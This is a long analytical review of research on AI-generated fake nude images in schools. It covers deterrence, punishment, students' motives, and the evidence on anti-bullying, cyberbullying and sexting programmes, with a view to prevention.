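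Many schools seem to write their rules only after an incident. In a 2024 survey, 54% of teachers who knew of a fake nude at their school had received a policy on the subject, compared with 25% of other teachers. Schools with a policy may also be better at noticing cases, which would explain part of the gap. Kristin Woelfel, one of the survey's researchers, told Banerji that policies should tell students whom to report to as well as what the punishment is, because the first reaction to a report can affect how well a victim recovers.

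### Does the threat of punishment deter students?

A punishment can deter only students who know about it. In 2024, 20% of high-school students said their school had made clear how it would punish someone for sharing a fake nude, and in 2025 only 15% did. Even fewer (13% and then 12%) said their school had told them the penalties could be severe and include criminal ones. Some students will have learned this from their parents or the news, but most schools have not yet tried the simplest deterrent, telling students the rule.

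In the 2025 survey, 80% of students said criminal penalties would be effective at preventing students from sharing fake nudes. 77% said the same of expulsion, 75% of telling the student's parents, and 45% of short suspensions. These are guesses about other people's behaviour, mostly by students who would never share such an image, so they do not measure deterrence. But telling parents rated nearly as high as criminal penalties, and a school can do it the same day in every case it confirms, whereas prosecution is slow and uncertain.

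Research on crime also suggests that the speed and certainty of punishment deserve more attention than its severity. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of being caught deters people much more reliably than a longer sentence does. Most of the research he reviewed concerned adults, but this probably applies to teenagers too. A boy who makes an image out of curiosity or for a dare is unlikely to have considered whether he would be suspended for a week or expelled.

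A boy's chance of being caught probably rises with the number of people he targets. Suppose each victim independently had a 23% chance of reporting him to the school, the share in Thorn's survey. If he had ten victims, the chance that at least one would report him would be 1 − 0.77¹⁰, or about 93%. The real figures will differ, because victims in the same school talk to each other and some never learn about the image. Still, a boy who targets one girl and shows the image to two friends has good reason to expect no consequences.

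Whether students are caught also depends on how adults respond to reports. Families of 13 students are suing Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania over about 350 fake images of at least 59 girls. They allege that the school received an anonymous tip in November 2023 but neither reported it nor investigated it properly, and that two boys kept making images until at least May 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) notes that the court has made no findings and that the filing does not include the school's response. If the allegations are true, a prompt investigation could have spared some of the victims, regardless of the punishment that followed.

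The criminal case took much longer. The boys admitted 59 felony counts in March 2026, almost two years after the last images in the complaint. They were 16 by then, so they were 13 or 14 in November 2023. The judge gave each six months' probation and 60 hours of community service, barred them from contacting the victims and ordered payments of $12,000 for counselling (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation*). If they stay out of trouble, the court could expunge the case after two years (WHYY's *Pa. teens get probation after using AI to create fake nudes*). A 13-year-old deciding whether to make an image is unlikely to be thinking about a hearing at 16.

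Anonymous accounts, missing platform data and international borders can also hinder British police and prosecutors in cases involving images from a mainstream chatbot, according to IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026). These obstacles are probably smaller inside a school, where classmates often know who first showed the image. That gives schools an advantage over the police, but only if someone is responsible for acting on reports, as an associate principal is at Buffalo Grove High School in Illinois.

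### Suspension and prosecution

The general evidence on suspension is discouraging. In 2008, an American Psychological Association task force reviewed zero-tolerance policies, which set fixed, usually severe penalties whatever the circumstances. It found no good evidence that these policies made schools safer. It also found that suspended students were more likely to misbehave later, but that could be because schools suspend the students who were most likely to misbehave anyway.

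A study by economists Andrew Bacher-Hicks, Stephen Billings and David Deming deals with this problem better by comparing similar students from the same neighbourhoods in Charlotte, North Carolina, who were sent to different middle schools after school boundaries were redrawn. Students sent to a school whose suspension rate was one standard deviation higher were 15–20% more likely to be arrested and jailed as adults. This is a strong reason to avoid routine suspensions, but the study covers all kinds of misconduct, and fake nudes account for very few suspensions.

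Fixed penalties can also hurt victims. A rule that ignores why a student fought would treat the expelled Louisiana girl like any other attacker. Severe penalties may make the perpetrator's friends less willing to report him. Firm discipline has some support, but as one part of an anti-bullying programme that also includes supervision and work with victims.

Prosecuting children does not seem to make them less likely to reoffend. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues reviewed 29 randomised trials, covering about 7,300 young people, for the Campbell Collaboration in 2010. Those who went through the juvenile courts reoffended at least as much as those released or referred to services. Few of the offences were sexual, and the trials could not show whether the existence of juvenile courts deters other teenagers. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which oversees the main treaty on children's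 rights, advised in 2019 keeping children out of court in most cases and detaining them only as a last resort.

Schools and courts still have reasons other than deterrence to act against a perpetrator. A suspension keeps him away from the victim at school for a few days, and moving him to other classes could reduce their contact without a long suspension. A court can ban contact or make him pay for counselling. Some students also see severe punishment as fair. In the 2024 survey, only 27% of girls agreed that jail was too harsh for sharing a fake nude, compared with 40% of boys.

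### Would banning the apps work better?

Prosecution and removal act only after the harm, as people who favour prevention point out. Laird and colleagues worry instead that contact with the police can start young perpetrators on a path from school to prison. They accept that law enforcement can help to deter students but do not want it to be the main response. App bans, by contrast, are meant to stop the image from being made. They are also the only measure here that could protect students in every school at once, including schools that would never run a programme.

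Their other objection is that students will find new tools. Some will, especially where developers are abroad and hard to prosecute. But removing apps from social media and search engines, where most of the makers in Thorn's survey had found them, would probably deter students who act on impulse, though not those determined to hurt someone. A ban could therefore reduce the number of makers but leave some of the most malicious cases, so schools would still need a procedure for handling reports.

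These laws are too new for good evidence of their effects on students. The EU ban is days old, and 2026–27 is the first full school year in which American platforms must follow the removal rule. The Take It Down Act can't explain the small fall in the share of American students who had heard of a case, because President Trump signed it only weeks before the 2024–25 school year ended.

State laws are better suited to evaluation, because states passed them at different times and researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare states. Existing surveys are too small for this. The Center for Democracy & Technology surveyed 1,030 students in 2025, or about 20 per state, of whom two or three would have heard of a case. Police records cover more people, but a new law may encourage victims to come forward, so recorded cases could rise even if the abuse became less common.

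## Is making a fake nude the same kind of act as bullying or harassment?

The four views differ partly on what a fake nude is: bullying, sexual abuse, misuse of a phone, or a crime that an app makes easy. The answer matters because a programme that reduces one behaviour is more likely to reduce another if both have the same causes. By the usual definitions, a fake nude that circulates in a school is almost always sexual harassment and often bullying too. The causes overlap less than the definitions do. The limited research on motives suggests that sharing a fake has a lot in common with bullying in front of an audience, while making one in private may not.

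### Two definitions and four hard cases

Making a fake nude may not meet any of the three criteria in the usual definition of bullying: intent to harm, repetition and an imbalance of power. The maker may be curious rather than hostile, make only one image, and be less popular than the girl in it. The CDC's definition is slightly looser because it also counts a single act that is very likely to be repeated. That covers most images that reach a group chat, where anyone can forward them.

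The power criterion is harder to apply. One 14-year-old boy in Thorn's survey said he had made a fake nude to get revenge on people who bullied him. His targets had more power before he made the image, but afterwards he could humiliate them in a way they could not undo. If an image can create the imbalance by itself, almost every fake nude meets the criterion, which then no longer separates bullying from other kinds of harm.

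Sexual harassment is unwanted sexual conduct, and its definitions usually focus on what the conduct does to the victim. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, such conduct is harassment if it has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity or creating a hostile or degrading environment. It doesn't have to be repeated or involve an imbalance of power. American law has a stricter test for when a victim can sue a school. The Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that harassment by other students must be so severe, pervasive and objectively offensive that it denies the victim equal access to education. An image on 200 phones would probably meet that test, but one that a boy showed to two friends might not.

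Suppose a boy makes an image once and never shows it to anyone, as about a quarter of the makers in Thorn's sample said they had done. If the girl never finds out, he hasn't bullied her in any ordinary sense, and it would be hard to argue that he has created a hostile environment. Making the image is still image-based sexual abuse. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) points out that AI tools turn a private fantasy about a classmate into something that can spread. A friend may borrow the phone, or the boy may decide to share the image after an argument. A school therefore has good reason to forbid making these images as well as sharing them.

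A boy who says he made the image as a joke is denying that he meant harm. That might clear him of bullying but not of harassment, where the effect on the victim is enough. The excuse is also weak because the victim's humiliation is usually the joke. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed 10 Australian adults who had made and shared fakes, and 15 victims. One man had made sexual images showing his male friends with other men, for stag parties, and thought they were funny. Another targeted a friend whom others were already teasing for seeming gay, which is hard to distinguish from homophobic bullying. If teenage boys do the same, it could help explain why Thorn found at least as many victims among boys as among girls.

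When 50 students forward an image, each may do it once, without ill will and without much power over the victim, so perhaps none of them is a bully when judged individually. The victim, however, is badly outnumbered and experiences the act 50 times. The usual definition of bullying fits this case poorly because it depends on identifying an individual bully, but the theory behind anti-bullying programmes fits it well because it concerns what the group rewards.

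School programmes can help least when a stranger makes the image. Four of the victims Flynn and colleagues interviewed said they were blackmailed by someone they had met online. One man refused to pay, and at least one of his friends received a fake of him. Lessons at the victim's school won't change the blackmailer's mind, but the school can still make it easier for victims to come forward, and can teach students not to pass on images from unknown accounts.

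### Who makes the images

Research on makers' motives is at an early stage, according to *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of the field. Thorn's 24 makers are among the few young Americans anyone has asked directly, and about half of them were aged 18 to 20. Of the 24, 74% had made images of women or girls, and 25% of men or boys. Most (70%) had downloaded the tool from their device's app store. A quarter had learned of it from a link someone sent them, so even a person who makes an image alone can have heard of the tool from a friend. About a quarter had shared the image with the person it showed, which could be anything from a threat to a misguided attempt at flirting.

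Survey results differ on how many makers are girls. Thorn found the same rate, 2%, among males and females, but it found too few makers to settle the question. Common Sense Media found that 11% of boys and 4% of girls had made AI sexual content, though not necessarily of a classmate. Debby Herbenick, a researcher on adolescent sexual behaviour who advised on that survey, told Fowler that the gap matches data on sexual harassment in schools. Given this evidence and the news reports, most makers are probably boys, but a programme only for boys would miss the minority who are girls.

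A Spanish survey found much higher rates. G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido (2026), in *AI altered explicit imagery abuse*, analysed answers from 1,210 people aged 16 to 29 in the summer of 2024. About 12% said they had made fake sexual content of someone close to them (6% among those aged 16 to 19), and about 13% said they had shared some. These figures are probably too high. The question did not mention consent, and a few careless answers can greatly inflate the measured rate of a rare behaviour. The question had three possible answers, so if 9% of respondents had clicked at random, about 3% of the sample would have been wrongly counted as having made such content.

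### Curiosity, status, revenge, sex and money

Almost every source mentions curiosity as a motive. A 15-year-old in Thorn's survey wanted to see what the result would look like. In the Australian interviews, makers mentioned curiosity but victims never did, which suggests that it is partly an excuse. Curiosity was also most common among makers over 35, who found the technology astonishing because they had grown up without it. Teenagers may lose interest sooner.

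The best evidence on status comes from research on sharing nudes without consent. Nygård, Nysæter and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Drivers of Nonconsensual Intimate Image Sharing*, reviewed 68 studies of teenagers and adults. Their definition included fakes, but the search ended in May 2024, so most of the evidence presumably concerns real images. Six of the studies asked people why they had shared an image:

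| Reason for sharing | Share of sharers giving it, lowest to highest study |
|---|---|
| Amusement | 22–62% |
| Carelessness | 2–48% |
| Showing off | 5–44% |
| Sexual reasons | 2–7% |
| Malice, spite or revenge | 1–7% |

People probably under-report malice because it sounds worse than fun. But interviews and observation of online groups also found that boys and men shared images to bond with each other and win admiration. Some swapped them like trading cards. Boys more often said they wanted to show off, while girls more often gave teasing or spite as a reason, though not consistently.

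A fake may bring a boy less status than a real nude, because it does not prove that a girl trusted him or slept with him. One man told Flynn and colleagues that his friends treated real images as trophies but admired his fakes for the skill involved. That admiration should fade now that making a fake with an app takes no skill. But if a boy passes the fake off as real, it does the girl more damage and brings him as much status as a real nude would.

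In *We're utterly ill-prepared to deal with something like this*, Wei, Yeung and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 teachers in ten US states, who expected similar motives. Most thought students would make fakes to bully someone. They expected boys to act together when bullying but alone when the motive was sexual, because other students would look down on that motive. One teacher doubted that the maker would gain much status, because everyone would be talking about the person in the image. None of the 17 knew of a case at their own school, so these are informed guesses.

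Revenge seems to be linked to romantic relationships. In the Australian interviews, makers and victims described a wish to cause harm only after a break-up or romantic rejection, and the teachers named the same likely triggers. Programmes on dating violence are most relevant to these cases. The 14-year-old who wanted revenge on his bullies is an exception, and his school might have prevented that image by stopping the bullying.

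Sexual interest is rarely a reason for sharing nudes, but it could easily matter more in making fakes. A person who forwards a real nude already has it and gains nothing sexually by passing it on, but a boy with a crush on a girl may make a fake of her for himself. Some of the teachers thought such a boy might see this as harmless because the body isn't really hers. Several warned that the image would not stay private, and one noted that a student could be in up to 70 group chats.

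Money appears to be the rarest motive among students, but one seller can have many victims. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a study of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes a student who learned to make fakes, produced 177 and sold them through Telegram. G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido also mention blackmail and sales in Spanish school cases. Only two of the American teachers thought of profit as a motive.

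G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido conclude that making fakes is more often playful or experimental, while sharing them is more often about profit or harm. If so, schools would need different messages for makers and sharers. The distinction is plausible, but this survey is weak evidence for it. Respondents were asked why they thought people in general create fakes, not why they had done it themselves. The main pattern was also nearly the same for makers and sharers, with fun and experimentation at one end and money and harm at the other, and many respondents had both made and shared fakes.

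### Do the same things predict all of these acts?

Bullying and sexual harassment have common roots. Espelage, Basile and Hamburger (2012) surveyed American middle-school students twice and found that those who bullied others or used homophobic taunts were more likely to report sexually harassing someone later. Moral disengagement, the habit of excusing harm by blaming the victim or playing down the injury, is also associated with many kinds of aggression. Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel (2014) combined studies of children and teenagers and found a modest but fairly reliable correlation of 0.28.

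Nygård and colleagues counted how many studies linked each trait or experience to sharing intimate images without consent. A study with mixed results can appear in more than one column. The last column is inference.

| Trait or experience | Linked to more sharing | No clear link | Linked to less sharing | Likely to predict fake nudes too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has shared the person's own images | 14 | 0 | 0 | Possibly |
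| Has received other people's images | 9 | 0 | 0 | Yes for forwarding, less clearly for making |
| Has sent nudes of themselves | 16 | 5 | 1 | Less likely, because a maker needs no real nude |
| Sexist attitudes | 3 | 0 | 0 | Yes, if a boy feels entitled to girls' bodies |
| Moral disengagement | 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes, because "it isn't real" is a ready excuse |
| Low empathy | 4 | 3 | 0 | Uncertain |
| Bullying others | 3 | 1 | 1 | Uncertain |

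The last row counts somewhat against the view that image abuse is just another form of bullying. If the same students did both, the link with bullying should be as consistent as the link with sexism, and it is not. However, only a few studies looked at either link, and counting studies gives a small one as much weight as a large one. Almost all of them surveyed people only once, so they cannot show whether the bullying or sexism came before the image abuse.

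Most of the evidence on what predicts making fake nudes comes from adults. Seven of the ten makers in the Australian interviews had also abused real intimate images, but they were aged 22 to 53. Flynn and colleagues also cite research in which people with more psychopathic traits judged making sexual fakes more leniently and were more inclined to do it. In the Spanish survey, the odds of having made a fake were about 1.5 times as high for men as for women, and 2.7 times as high at ages 20 to 24 as at 16 to 19. But age, sex, education and sexual orientation together explained very little of the variation in who had made one. A school could not use such traits to identify future makers without wrongly suspecting many students.

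The Thorn and Common Sense Media surveys included teenagers, but their published results do not relate making fake nudes to bullying, sexism or empathy. So it is still unclear whether the students who make them are the ones who already bully or harass others, which is the most useful question for schools. Researchers could find out cheaply by adding a question about making fake nudes to the large surveys that already cover bullying and harassment.

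The excuses for leaking real nudes and making fake ones, at least, differ in a way that lessons could address. In Thorn's *2025 youth perspectives on online safety*, 22% of minors blamed the victim when someone leaked real nudes. A girl who never took a nude is harder to blame, so the excuse becomes that the image is fake. Among teenagers who had seen AI sexual content, 23% told Common Sense Media that it was less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt".

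Most young people already believe that fake nudes harm the person shown. In Thorn's survey, 84% said they do and 9% said they do not. Thorn asked those who denied the harm or said it depended what would make them more likely to see it, and the most common answer (40%) was viewers believing the image was real. A lesson could make that point in a few minutes. It could also correct a legal mistake, since 20% of those aged 13 to 17 thought a minor could legally make a fake nude of another minor. As with lessons on harassment, though, better knowledge may not change what students do.

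### Matching programme ingredients to motives and stages

The table shows which motives and stages each common ingredient could affect. "Evidence" here means research on bullying, harassment or real nudes, not on fakes.

| Ingredient | Motives and stages it could affect | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group norms | Jokes and status; showing and forwarding | Amusement and showing off are common reasons for sharing nudes. KiVa, which works on bystanders' approval, reduces bullying victimisation. | Students would share fewer fakes if they expected friends to disapprove. |
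| Empathy | Jokes, curiosity and revenge; making and forwarding | Mixed: some studies link low empathy to sharing nudes and others find no link. | Teaching empathy would make students stop before making or forwarding a fake. |
| Supervision of places | No motive, only opportunity; showing images at school | Students experienced harassment less often in New York schools that used building measures, including patrols of hot spots. | Staff would notice students gathering round a phone. |
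| Consent lessons | Curiosity and sexual interest; making | Lessons improve knowledge, but on their own did not reduce harassment in New York. | Students who learn that making an image is abuse, even if nobody sees it, would make fewer. |
| Case handling | Revenge by bullied students; further making and sharing after a report | KiVa and the Olweus programme both include it, but their trials did not test it separately. | Quick action would limit the number of victims and give bullied students an alternative to revenge. |

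None of these ingredients does much when the motive is money. A student who sells images cares more about customers than about classmates' approval, and a blackmailer may live in another country. Dealing with those cases depends mainly on the police, the platforms and action against the apps. Staff can start case handling without knowing the motive, which helps when their only explanation comes from the person who made the image.

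## Do school programmes change what students do online?

Even if fake nudes and bullying share some causes, a school programme can help only if it changes what students do on their own phones, often at home and in chats that no teacher can see. Researchers have tested this many times for cyberbullying, which is bullying through phones or the internet. On average, school programmes reduce it modestly, by about as much as they reduce bullying in person. There is much less evidence on sexual images, and most findings about online safety lessons concern what students know rather than what they do.

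### Programmes that measured cyberbullying

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Decrease Cyberbullying Perpetration* (Polanin, Espelage and Grotpeter, 2020) combined 50 studies of school students, whose average age was 13. The review included general programmes against violence or bullying as well as programmes aimed at cyberbullying, as long as the study measured cyberbullying. The table shows how far abuse fell relative to the comparison groups, in standard deviations (SD).

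| Outcome | All programmes: reduction in SD (95% interval) | General programmes | Programmes aimed at cyberbullying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberbullying perpetration | 0.19 (0.09 to 0.28) | 0.15 (−0.01 to 0.30) | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.30) |
| Cyberbullying victimisation | 0.13 (0.05 to 0.21) | 0.11 (−0.02 to 0.23) | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.24) |
| In-person bullying perpetration | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.28) | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.10) | 0.26 (0.13 to 0.39) |
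| In-person bullying victimisation | 0.16 (0.05 to 0.27) | 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.11) | 0.25 (0.11 to 0.39) |

A reduction of 0.13 SD corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.27, close to the 1.24 that the Campbell review found for ordinary victimisation. About 15% of American students aged 12 to 18 have been cyberbullied, according to American Institutes for Research's *Effective Interventions That Decrease Cyberbullying Perpetration and Victimization* (2022), a summary of the journal version of the review. At that rate, a school of 1,000 would have 150 victims, and an average programme would reduce that to about 122, with a confidence interval of 108 to 139.

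*Are cyberbullying intervention and prevention programs effective?* (Gaffney, Farrington and colleagues, 2019) found a similar result across 26 evaluations. Programmes reduced perpetration by 10–15% and victimisation by about 14%. The two reviews share many studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But in the 2019 review, randomised trials showed larger effects than other studies, which is reassuring because weaker designs often exaggerate a programme's benefits.

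Unreported results are a bigger worry. Polanin and colleagues note that researchers who test anti-bullying programmes often measure cyberbullying without publishing the result. They emailed 600 researchers to ask for missing data, heard back from 75 and added three more studies to their analysis. The true average effect may therefore be smaller than the one in the table.

The studies are also short and old. Researchers measured outcomes an average of 22 weeks apart, although the few studies with a later follow-up found about the same reduction in perpetration. Polanin and colleagues last searched for studies in August 2019, before nudify apps existed in their current form. Newer reviews do not necessarily contain newer trials. *Effects of bystander interventions on school bullying* (Bezerra, Florêncio and colleagues, 2026) was published in November 2026, but the most recent study in it dates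 from 2020.

Bezerra and colleagues limited their review to programmes that involve bystanders, and only two studies provided usable figures on the share of students who cyberbullied others. Together, these studies had 14,101 participants and found a 7% reduction, with an interval from a 39% reduction to a 40% increase. Bezerra and colleagues rate the certainty of this result as very low. It doesn't contradict the larger reviews, but it shows how little evidence there is on this particular kind of programme.

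Researchers have also tested few programmes more than once. In the 2020 review, a programme called EMOTIC had the largest effects on both perpetration and victimisation, but the evidence came from a single non-randomised study. Polanin and colleagues thought Cyberprogram 2.0 was the most promising because it had the second-largest effect on perpetration and two randomised evaluations. The students in both evaluations were about 14, a more relevant age for fake nudes than the primary-school ages in many anti-bullying trials.

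### Do general programmes work as well online?

Polanin and colleagues conclude that general programmes do not reduce cyberbullying and that schools need programmes aimed at it. Their figures do not support such a firm conclusion. For both perpetration and victimisation, the confidence interval for general programmes just includes zero and the one for cyberbullying programmes does not, but the estimates are close. The differences between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61 for perpetration and 0.62 for victimisation).

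The review's appendix also lists at least two evaluations of KiVa and one of the Olweus programme as studies of cyberbullying programmes, although both programmes address bullying in general. This may help explain the strangest result in the table, that cyberbullying programmes reduced in-person bullying while general programmes, which are meant to reduce it, hardly changed it. The Campbell review's 100 evaluations give a much better estimate of how general programmes affect in-person bullying.

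*Effects of the KiVa Antibullying Program on Cyberbullying and Cybervictimization Frequency* (Williford, Elledge and colleagues, 2013) analyses answers from about 18,400 students in the Finnish trial of KiVa. Students in KiVa schools became victims of cyberbullying less often than those in comparison schools, but only those younger than the sample's average age cyberbullied others less often. KiVa's effect on ordinary bullying was also weaker in the older grades. These results suggest that a similar programme may work less well for 14-year-olds who make fake nudes.

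The English trial of Learning Together gives a more hopeful result for teenagers. Its lessons covered bullying and aggression without singling out the internet. *Broader impacts of an intervention to transform school environments on student behaviour* reports these shares of students:

| Outcome | After two years: Learning Together vs comparison | After three years: Learning Together vs comparison |
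|---|---|---|
| Someone had bullied them online in the past three months | 11.4% vs 14.2% | 9.7% vs 11.6% (not statistically clear) |
| They had ever bullied someone online | 7.7% vs 8.3% (not statistically clear) | 7.0% vs 9.5% |

After three years, the gap in perpetration amounted to 25 fewer perpetrators in a school of 1,000, and the adjusted odds were 35% lower. This would be impressive for a programme that wasn't designed to reduce cyberbullying. After two years, boys in the programme also had clearly lower odds of having cyberbullied someone (odds ratio 0.61), while girls did not. The result for boys is relevant here because most makers of fake nudes are probably boys.

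There are reasons to doubt it, though. The researchers chose these outcomes after the trial, and they acknowledge that the pattern over time is inconsistent. The perpetration question asked whether students had *ever* bullied someone online, so the share answering yes should hardly fall as the same students get older. But in the Learning Together schools it fell from 8.6% at the start to 7.0%. Some students moved schools, but others must have forgotten, read the question as being about recent behaviour, or become less willing to admit to bullying. If the programme made them less willing to admit it, part of its apparent benefit is not real.

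ViSC, the Austrian anti-bullying programme, also seems to have reduced cyberbullying. *Prevention of cyberbullying and cyber Victimization* reports a randomised trial of 2,042 students in 18 schools that found less perpetration and victimisation in the programme schools. However, the programme's developers ran the trial, and ViSC's effects on ordinary bullying largely disappeared in other countries.

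Dating Matters, a programme on dating violence, may also have reduced cyberbullying among girls. Vivolo-Kantor and colleagues reported in 2021 that girls in Dating Matters schools had cyberbullying scores about a tenth lower, both as victims and as perpetrators, than girls in schools that used only Safe Dates. They did not report the same overall benefit for boys. Learning Together showed the opposite pattern, so schools cannot count on either programme to reach one sex in particular.

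### Media Heroes, a programme built for cyberbullying

Media Heroes is a German programme in which trained teachers cover cyberbullying during ordinary lessons. Students learn what cyberbullying is, what the law says about it and how to protect themselves online. They also practise seeing a situation from the victim's side and discuss what the class should tolerate. The full version has one 90-minute session a week for ten weeks, and a short version has four 90-minute sessions in one day.

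Wölfer, Schultze-Krumbholz and colleagues (2014), in *Prevention 2.0*, tested both versions in 35 classes at five schools in a large German city. The schools randomly assigned their classes to the full version, the short version or no programme. The researchers analysed questionnaires that 593 students, aged 13 on average, answered before the programme and about nine months later. Over that time, cyberbullying rose in the classes without the programme, stayed level with the short version and fell with the full version. Only the full version differed clearly from no programme, but the trial could not show that it was better than the short one.

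In the comparison classes, cyberbullying rose among students aged 11 to 13 but not among older ones. This suggests that early adolescence is a good time to act, because a programme can succeed then by preventing an increase. For fake nudes, the equivalent would be to start before many students have tried an app that makes them.

Chaux and colleagues reported in 2016 that Media Heroes had also reduced ordinary bullying, again more with the full version, but they found no reduction in victimisation, online or in person. Fewer bullies should eventually mean fewer victims, so perhaps the students who stopped had done the least harm, or some had learned not to admit to bullying. The trial also relied on the programme's developers and on students' own reports. Classes with and without the programme shared a school, so some group chats probably included students from both, which could have hidden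 some of the benefit.

This evidence does not show that cyberbullying programmes work better against online bullying than good general ones, or that a general programme is enough. Polanin and colleagues suggest adding material on cyberbullying to existing anti-bullying programmes. The same approach would suit fake nudes, and a school that already runs KiVa would not have to pay for a second programme.

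### Cyberbullying when schools closed

In *The COVID-19 Pandemic Disrupted Both School Bullying and Cyberbullying*, Bacher-Hicks, Goodman and colleagues (2021) found that Google searches about both kinds of bullying fell sharply when American schools closed in March 2020 and stayed low while students learned from home. This suggests that cyberbullying fell, although many people had expected it to rise because children would spend more time online.

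The researchers first checked whether searches tracked real bullying. Before the pandemic, searches fell in the summer holidays and rose again when school started. States where more high-school students said in a government survey that they had been bullied also had more searches about bullying (a correlation of 0.45). Searches about school bullying were about 30% more common than searches about cyberbullying, nearly the same ratio as in the survey, where 19.2% of students reported school bullying and 14.8% reported cyberbullying.

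They then used searches from 2016 to 2019 to predict each state's search levels for every later month, allowing for the time of year and a slight downward trend. From March to May 2020, searches about school bullying were 35% lower than predicted and searches about cyberbullying were 30% lower. In summer, when students would not have been at school anyway, searches about bullying were close to the predicted level. From September 2020 to February 2021, they were again lower than predicted, by 40% for school bullying and 30% for cyberbullying.

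The most useful comparison is between states that reopened schools at different rates. In autumn and winter, searches about bullying were an estimated 42% below normal where all schools stayed remote, but only 19% below normal where every school offered teaching in person. Where schools were fully open, cyberbullying searches returned almost to normal, while school bullying searches recovered only about halfway.

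This suggests that contact at school contributes to online abuse. Students fall out, flirt, compete and embarrass each other at school, then carry on by phone. Without those encounters, they have fewer reasons to attack each other and less of a shared audience, even if they are online all day. Earlier research that Bacher-Hicks and colleagues cite also found that cyberbullying rarely happens without bullying in person. If the same is true of fake nudes, a school could reduce them by changing how students treat each other during the day, without seeing their private messages.

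But where schools reopened, teenagers were probably also freer to see friends and go to parties, so the study cannot separate the effect of school from that of the rest of their social lives. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that schools that reopened kept students in smaller groups and supervised them more closely. This may be why searches about school bullying stayed below normal, and it mildly supports the building measures that worked in the New York trial.

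Search data also do not show whether a victim, a parent, a teacher or a bully typed the words, or why. A parent who sees a child's lessons on a laptop may feel less need to look up the signs of bullying, and a student who is no longer at school may not look up how to report it. The data also exclude searches for other words, such as "harassment", which a girl who has found a fake nude of herself might well use.

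Growth in total searches is only a minor problem for this measure. Google reports searches about a topic as a share of all searches, so the share would fall if people searched more for everything else. By one estimate the researchers cite, total American searches rose from 11.9 billion in January 2020 to 12.7 billion in April. If the number of bullying searches had stayed the same, their share would have fallen by only about 6%.

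In a Canadian survey cited by Bacher-Hicks and colleagues, fewer students in grades 4 to 12 reported being bullied during the pandemic than before it, and reports of cyberbullying fell less than reports of bullying in person. Canadian online searches about bullying also fell, but those about cyberbullying fell more. According to Healthy Debate, searches about bullying were 28% lower in the 2020–21 and 2021–22 school years than before the pandemic, and searches about cyberbullying were 44% lower. Searches are clearly a rough guide to how much bullying changed.

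Fake nudes may depend less on daily contact than cyberbullying does. A boy who makes an image out of sexual curiosity needs only a photograph and an app, so he could have made it during a school closure. The school-closure evidence is therefore more relevant to images that students make as jokes, for status or after a quarrel. It is also more relevant to sharing, since the people most interested in a fake are usually those who see the victim every day.

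### Lessons on sexting and shared nudes

Lessons on sexting (sending sexual messages or pictures) are closer to the subject, but there is much less evidence on them. *School prevention of non-consensual sexting among middle adolescents*, a Greek evaluation, describes effective, research-based school programmes against sharing such material without consent as "almost absent". The Greek programme builds on TABBY, a European programme on bullying and online threats, and the evaluation tested whether making students aware of sexual preoccupation also helps. This addition makes sense for fake nudes, because most anti-bullying programmes ignore sexual motives.

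Some sexting lessons mainly try to persuade teenagers not to send nudes of themselves, which does nothing to prevent fakes. The relevant outcomes are whether students make sexual images of other people, forward them, or pressure others to send them. A trial that combines these with consensual sexting in one score could report success because consensual sexting fell, even if abuse did not.

Trials are less likely to detect a change in nude-sharing among younger students because fewer of them do it. The National Centre for Social Research (2023), in its plan for a British randomised trial, cites a 2019 survey in which 4% of 13-year-olds had shared a nude, compared with 7% of 14-year-olds and 17% of teenagers aged 15 and over. In a year group of 200 13-year-olds, that would be about eight students, and a programme that prevented a quarter of these cases would reduce the number to about six.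 Lessons probably have to come before the behaviour becomes common, which is also when their effect is hardest to show.

Studies of other kinds of online safety lessons show more clearly whether students learn from them and whether they behave differently afterwards. A 2011 review by Mishna and colleagues found only three eligible studies of programmes against online abuse. Students learned more about internet safety, but their risky behaviour online did not clearly change. One of the three programmes was i-SAFE, an American internet safety course. Polanin and colleagues later found that it had the smallest effect on cyberbullying perpetration of the named programmes in their review.

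A more recent trial had much the same outcome. In 2023, Jones, Mitchell and Beseler reported a cluster randomised trial of Be Internet Awesome, Google's online safety course for children, in American elementary schools. Children who took the course knew more about online safety and felt more able to deal with problems online, but they did not report less cyberbullying or seek help more often.

These courses covered many subjects briefly, and the children were younger than most students who make fake nudes. But programmes on gender-based violence have also improved older students' knowledge more than their behaviour. The full version of Media Heroes did better, perhaps because students practised taking the victim's side over ten weeks instead of only hearing about risks. Its short version did not clearly reduce cyberbullying, even though it lasted six hours.

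### Lessons on fake nudes

Several organisations now offer material on fake nudes. Common Sense's *Deepfake Nudes & Consent*, created with Thorn, is a free 45-minute lesson. Students learn what the images are and why making or sharing them without permission violates consent. They then discuss a dilemma about students sharing a fake, including how to support the person in it. The materials include two videos, one with teenagers' views on how the images affect people.

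The lesson's content fits what researchers know about students' excuses. Some teenagers told Common Sense Media that "no one gets hurt", and the lesson teaches that fake images cause real harm. Its dilemma covers sharing, where friends' reactions probably matter most. The lesson gives less attention to making an image alone, although it defines this as a violation of consent.

One such lesson probably would not do much on its own. It is an eighth as long as the short version of Media Heroes and a twentieth as long as the full one. Its stated goals are for students to explain, describe and explore, and Common Sense cites no evaluation of it on the lesson's page. A school could reasonably use it to tell every student that making a fake nude is abuse and where to report one. That would be worth 45 minutes, even if few students changed their behaviour.

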